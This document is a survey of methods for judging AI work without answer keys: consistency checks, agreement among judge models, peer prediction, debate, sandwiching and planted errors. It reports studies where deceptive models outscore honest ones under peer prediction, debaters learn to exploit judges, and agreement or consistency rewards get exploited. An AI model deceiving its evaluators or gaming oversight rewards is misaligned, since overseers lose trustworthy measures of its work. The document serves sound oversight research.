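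Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the same idea to other kinds of question. A tester chooses questions whose true answers must have a known relationship, asks the model each one separately, and checks whether its answers have that relationship. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, but the check can't identify which.

Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, so people couldn't directly judge whether its ratings of positions were right. But on a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position can't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 of these positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In a position from a master-level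 game, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Counting Leela's wins would not have revealed these errors.

The checks also work on judgments that people dispute. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned violations into a score. They calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning from a market that starts at the model's probabilities and adjusts its prices as the bettor trades. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, then

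guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.7 and 0.5 this gives 0.043, more than four times the 0.01 at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. The measure is stricter when probabilities are near 0 or 1. The sums of 0.5 and 0.6 and of 0.89 and 0.01 are both 0.1 away from 1, but the guaranteed profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, they ran ten kinds of check on forecasts from eight language models. The events had already happened, but only after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The table shows how closely inconsistency went with worse Brier scores across the forecasters:

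| Measure | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check tests whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second event given the first, equals the chance of both. It did very well, but it was the best of ten checks, tested on a small group of forecasters. The combined score did only slightly better than an ordinary exam, so much of the correlation may exist because stronger models are better at both forecasting and logic.

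A more serious problem is that consistency can improve when accuracy does not. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks but is useless. Consistency is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, so a developer who used it as a training reward could end up with a model whose answers are consistent but wrong.

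### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating how often raters make mistakes when nobody has the right answers. Its simplest version needs three judges, who each label the same pieces of work as good or bad. This version assumes that half the work is good, that each judge is as accurate on good work as on bad, and that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, so one judge's mistake on a piece doesn't change the chance that another judge will get it wrong.

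Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Now let c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂

Suppose the judges' true accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The tester doesn't know this, and sees only how often each pair agrees:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
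|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 0.62 | c₁c₂ = 0.24 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 0.74 | c₁c₃ = 0.48 |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 0.66 | c₂c₃ = 0.32 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36, so c₁ is 0.6 and the first judge's accuracy is 0.8. Dividing 0.24 and 0.48 by 0.6 gives 0.4 and 0.8 for the other two judges, so their accuracies are 0.7 and 0.9.

The negative square root also fits the data, and would mean that the judges are right 20%, 30% and 10% of the time. To rule this out, the tester has to assume that the judges do better than guessing. Two judges would not be enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns.

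The full method allows for judges who are, say, harsher on good work than on bad. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority verdicts, and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving better judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the labels and error rates stop changing much.

#### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

The calculation treats all agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. If two judges have the same accuracy a, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

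disagreement = 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the judges stop disagreeing and the method rates them as nearly perfect, however often they are wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, the three judges picked the labelled answer 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Any two judges with exactly those averages would agree on 84% of the pairs, and the calculation above would put their accuracy at 91%. On another dataset, the judges were right 92% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The calculation would put their accuracy there at 97%, which implies an error rate of 3% when the actual rate was 8%.

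Adding judges doesn't help much. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid–Skene method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the right answers.

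Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But the judges were also worth only about two independent votes on a different kind of task, choosing the better of two responses.

The same pattern appears in law. On questions from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a tester without the answer key would not know which one.

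Shared mistakes also favour some models over others. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This method overrated models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company, because their wrong answers were marked correct when they matched the key. It underrated stronger models because their correct answers were marked wrong when the key was wrong.

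More varied judges make more independent errors, but they may also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, but GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

Another approach is to model which judges tend to fail together, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does. But verdicts alone don't show whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without the independence assumption, testers can calculate only a range instead of a single answer, much like the worst-case bounds on a benchmark score. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the shared errors on a small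 set of examples with trusted answers, which testers of open-ended work lack.

Developers sometimes use agreement as a training reward too. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more prone to shared errors, and easier to exploit, as it relies less on independent evidence.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other answers. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody could check what they said. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert reads is the source, and the one whose answer it predicts is the target:

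source's score = ln P(target's answer, given the source's) − ln P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.02 at first and 0.05 after reading the source's answer. The source scores ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.92. A misleading answer that lowered the probability to 0.01 would have scored −0.69. Every model serves as both source and target, and its final score is its average score as a source.

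The idea is that an informed answer reveals something about the world, and therefore about what other informed models will say. Qiu and colleagues draw on a proof that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. They show that this holds approximately for models with different beliefs, provided the group is large and varied. The proofs do not cover several models lying together.

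In one experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Then training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary model judge with 7 billion parameters gave worse results.

The size gap between the expert and the models may even have helped peer prediction. Model judges did worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with models over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on information from the source because it is less able to work out the answer itself, so the quality of that information makes a bigger difference.

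A test on individual answers was less encouraging. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. Such correlations are usually low because each answer is either right or wrong, but that doesn't explain the change of sign. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, so the method still needs an answer key at the start.

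Deception is another weak point. In a group of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a smaller expert, results were mixed only when three of the four were deceptive.

The method can reward models for saying what they believe, but even if they are all honest, it can still reward shared mistakes. If most models believe the same false claim about a market, a model that repeats it helps the expert predict the others' answers and earns a high score.

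### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or weaker model picks the winner. If the question is whether to start a project, one model would argue for starting it and the other against. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

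Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most versions, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten little-known developments in science and technology. All the judges in this table were people:

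| Study | Debaters | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | 80% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate helped in three of the four comparisons, and the exception used AI debaters from 2023 that argued poorly for wrong answers. But the judges in Carro and colleagues' study had only two options, so they scored only slightly above chance after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had started at 41.3% because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic, so the main effect of debate was to correct a mistake. When several people judged the same debate and the researchers weighted their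 votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar models, a lone correct judge abandoned its answer more often than a lone incorrect judge.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps by having one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic say whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decide whether the solution was right. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mainly by making it reject more wrong solutions. In those three, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither was true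 in the other two. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, and testers can check both conditions before using debate.

A single criticism worked about as well as several rounds of argument and takes less effort. It also suits work that a judge can partly verify. For example, if a critic says that code fails on a certain input, the judge can run the code on that input, but the judge has no such test for a criticism that a project will distract the team from better ones.

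Some developers also use debate for training. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result at the end. A method such as debate succeeds if it brings the non-experts' results close to what experts would have achieved. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to users who want software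 but can't fully specify or check it.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in which people chatted with a model. Some answered specialised exam questions, and others answered questions about a long story with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read it all.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
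|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With help, people closed 55% of the gap to experts on the exam and 63% on the story. But only four people did each task, and the researchers had excluded one other person from each group for doing too well without help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, and used answer keys instead of experts at the end. Someone supervising a model on a question nobody can answer would get neither kind of feedback.

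Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they talked to the model for more than one turn. This suggests that some of the success came from the simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. That strategy fails when the model is sometimes wrong but already gets right every question the person could answer.

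Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people harder questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model, so they would have scored higher by accepting its answers every time. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no clear advantage overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even false ones.

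These experiments used older models, but newer ones won't necessarily make supervision easier. As a model's knowledge grows, an ordinary person can correct fewer of its mistakes. Sandwiching becomes impossible once no expert can do the task better than the model.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some predictions can be scored later, once the answer is known. A forecaster can state a probability today and receive a Brier score when the event happens or doesn't. A model can predict whether a published experiment will replicate, and a second laboratory can repeat it. This is the only method in this section that eventually provides an answer to check against, and no model can influence that answer by being persuasive.

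Waiting for outcomes can take so long that the result is no longer useful. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently measured, they will double more than six times during a two-year project, and by then few people will care about the model that gave the advice. Testers can ask about past events instead, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Paleka and colleagues therefore built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so testers can score a model's consistency now and its accuracy once the questions resolve.

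Luck also makes individual outcomes weak evidence. If events of some kind have a 0.7 chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 0.7 can expect a Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 0.5 can expect 0.25. But on any single question, the first forecaster scores either 0.16 better than the second or 0.24 worse, and the standard deviation of this difference is 0.18. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions resolve. A company that starts five projects a year would need 17 years to collect that many, and it would still learn nothing about the projects it turned down.

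### Testing a method where nobody knows the answer

Researchers have mostly validated these methods on tasks with known answers, because they had no other way to tell whether the methods worked. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with forecasts that had already resolved. Elasky and colleagues used coding and logic problems that a program could grade, and they say their explanation remains untested on less checkable work. Anyone who uses such a method on open-ended work assumes that it will do as well there as on checkable tasks, and the same kind of assumption makes benchmark scores hard to interpret.

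Qiu and colleagues' results show how badly that assumption can fail. They tested peer prediction on questions from many subjects and compared its scores with the models' actual accuracy:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All subjects outside science, technology and mathematics | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
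| General knowledge | −0.56 |

A tester who validated the method on mathematics and then used it on the humanities would have gotten almost meaningless scores. The researchers could discover this only because their humanities questions also had an answer key. Advice, essays and research plans might be even less like mathematics than those questions are.

One partial remedy is to mix cases with known outcomes in with the others. A company could ask a model or a panel of judges to assess new proposals alongside past projects whose results it never published. If the assessors can't tell which are which, they can't take special care over the ones that can be checked. But the company only has results for projects that somebody approved, and a method may work better on those than on the proposals people usually reject.

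Testers can also develop a method on easy tasks, predict how well it will do on harder ones, and check the prediction against answers they have kept back. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether supervision keeps working as problems get harder and models get stronger. Early evidence is mixed at best. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four games in which every method of supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. A steady trend would justify some confidence about slightly harder tasks of the same kind, but a task's difficulty doesn't determine whether its answer can be checked. Even an easy question about a friend's career may have no correct answer to check against.

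Planting errors requires no answer key for the work as a whole. The protocol in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) starts with a reference that people have independently verified and changes one thing in it. The tester then gives the altered version to a model, both with neutral instructions and with an explicit request to look for errors, and checks whether the model finds the change. A tester could do the same with a business plan by making one of its costs ten times too small. People will agree that this made the plan worse, even if they disagree about how good it is.

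Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 50 real errors and the reviewer missed about 20. If the real errors are only half as easy to find, there were about 100 and the reviewer missed about 70. The counts don't show which assumption is right, and people tend to plant errors that are easy to define, such as a wrong unit or a false number. Poor priorities are much harder to plant, because people would first have to agree on the right ones.
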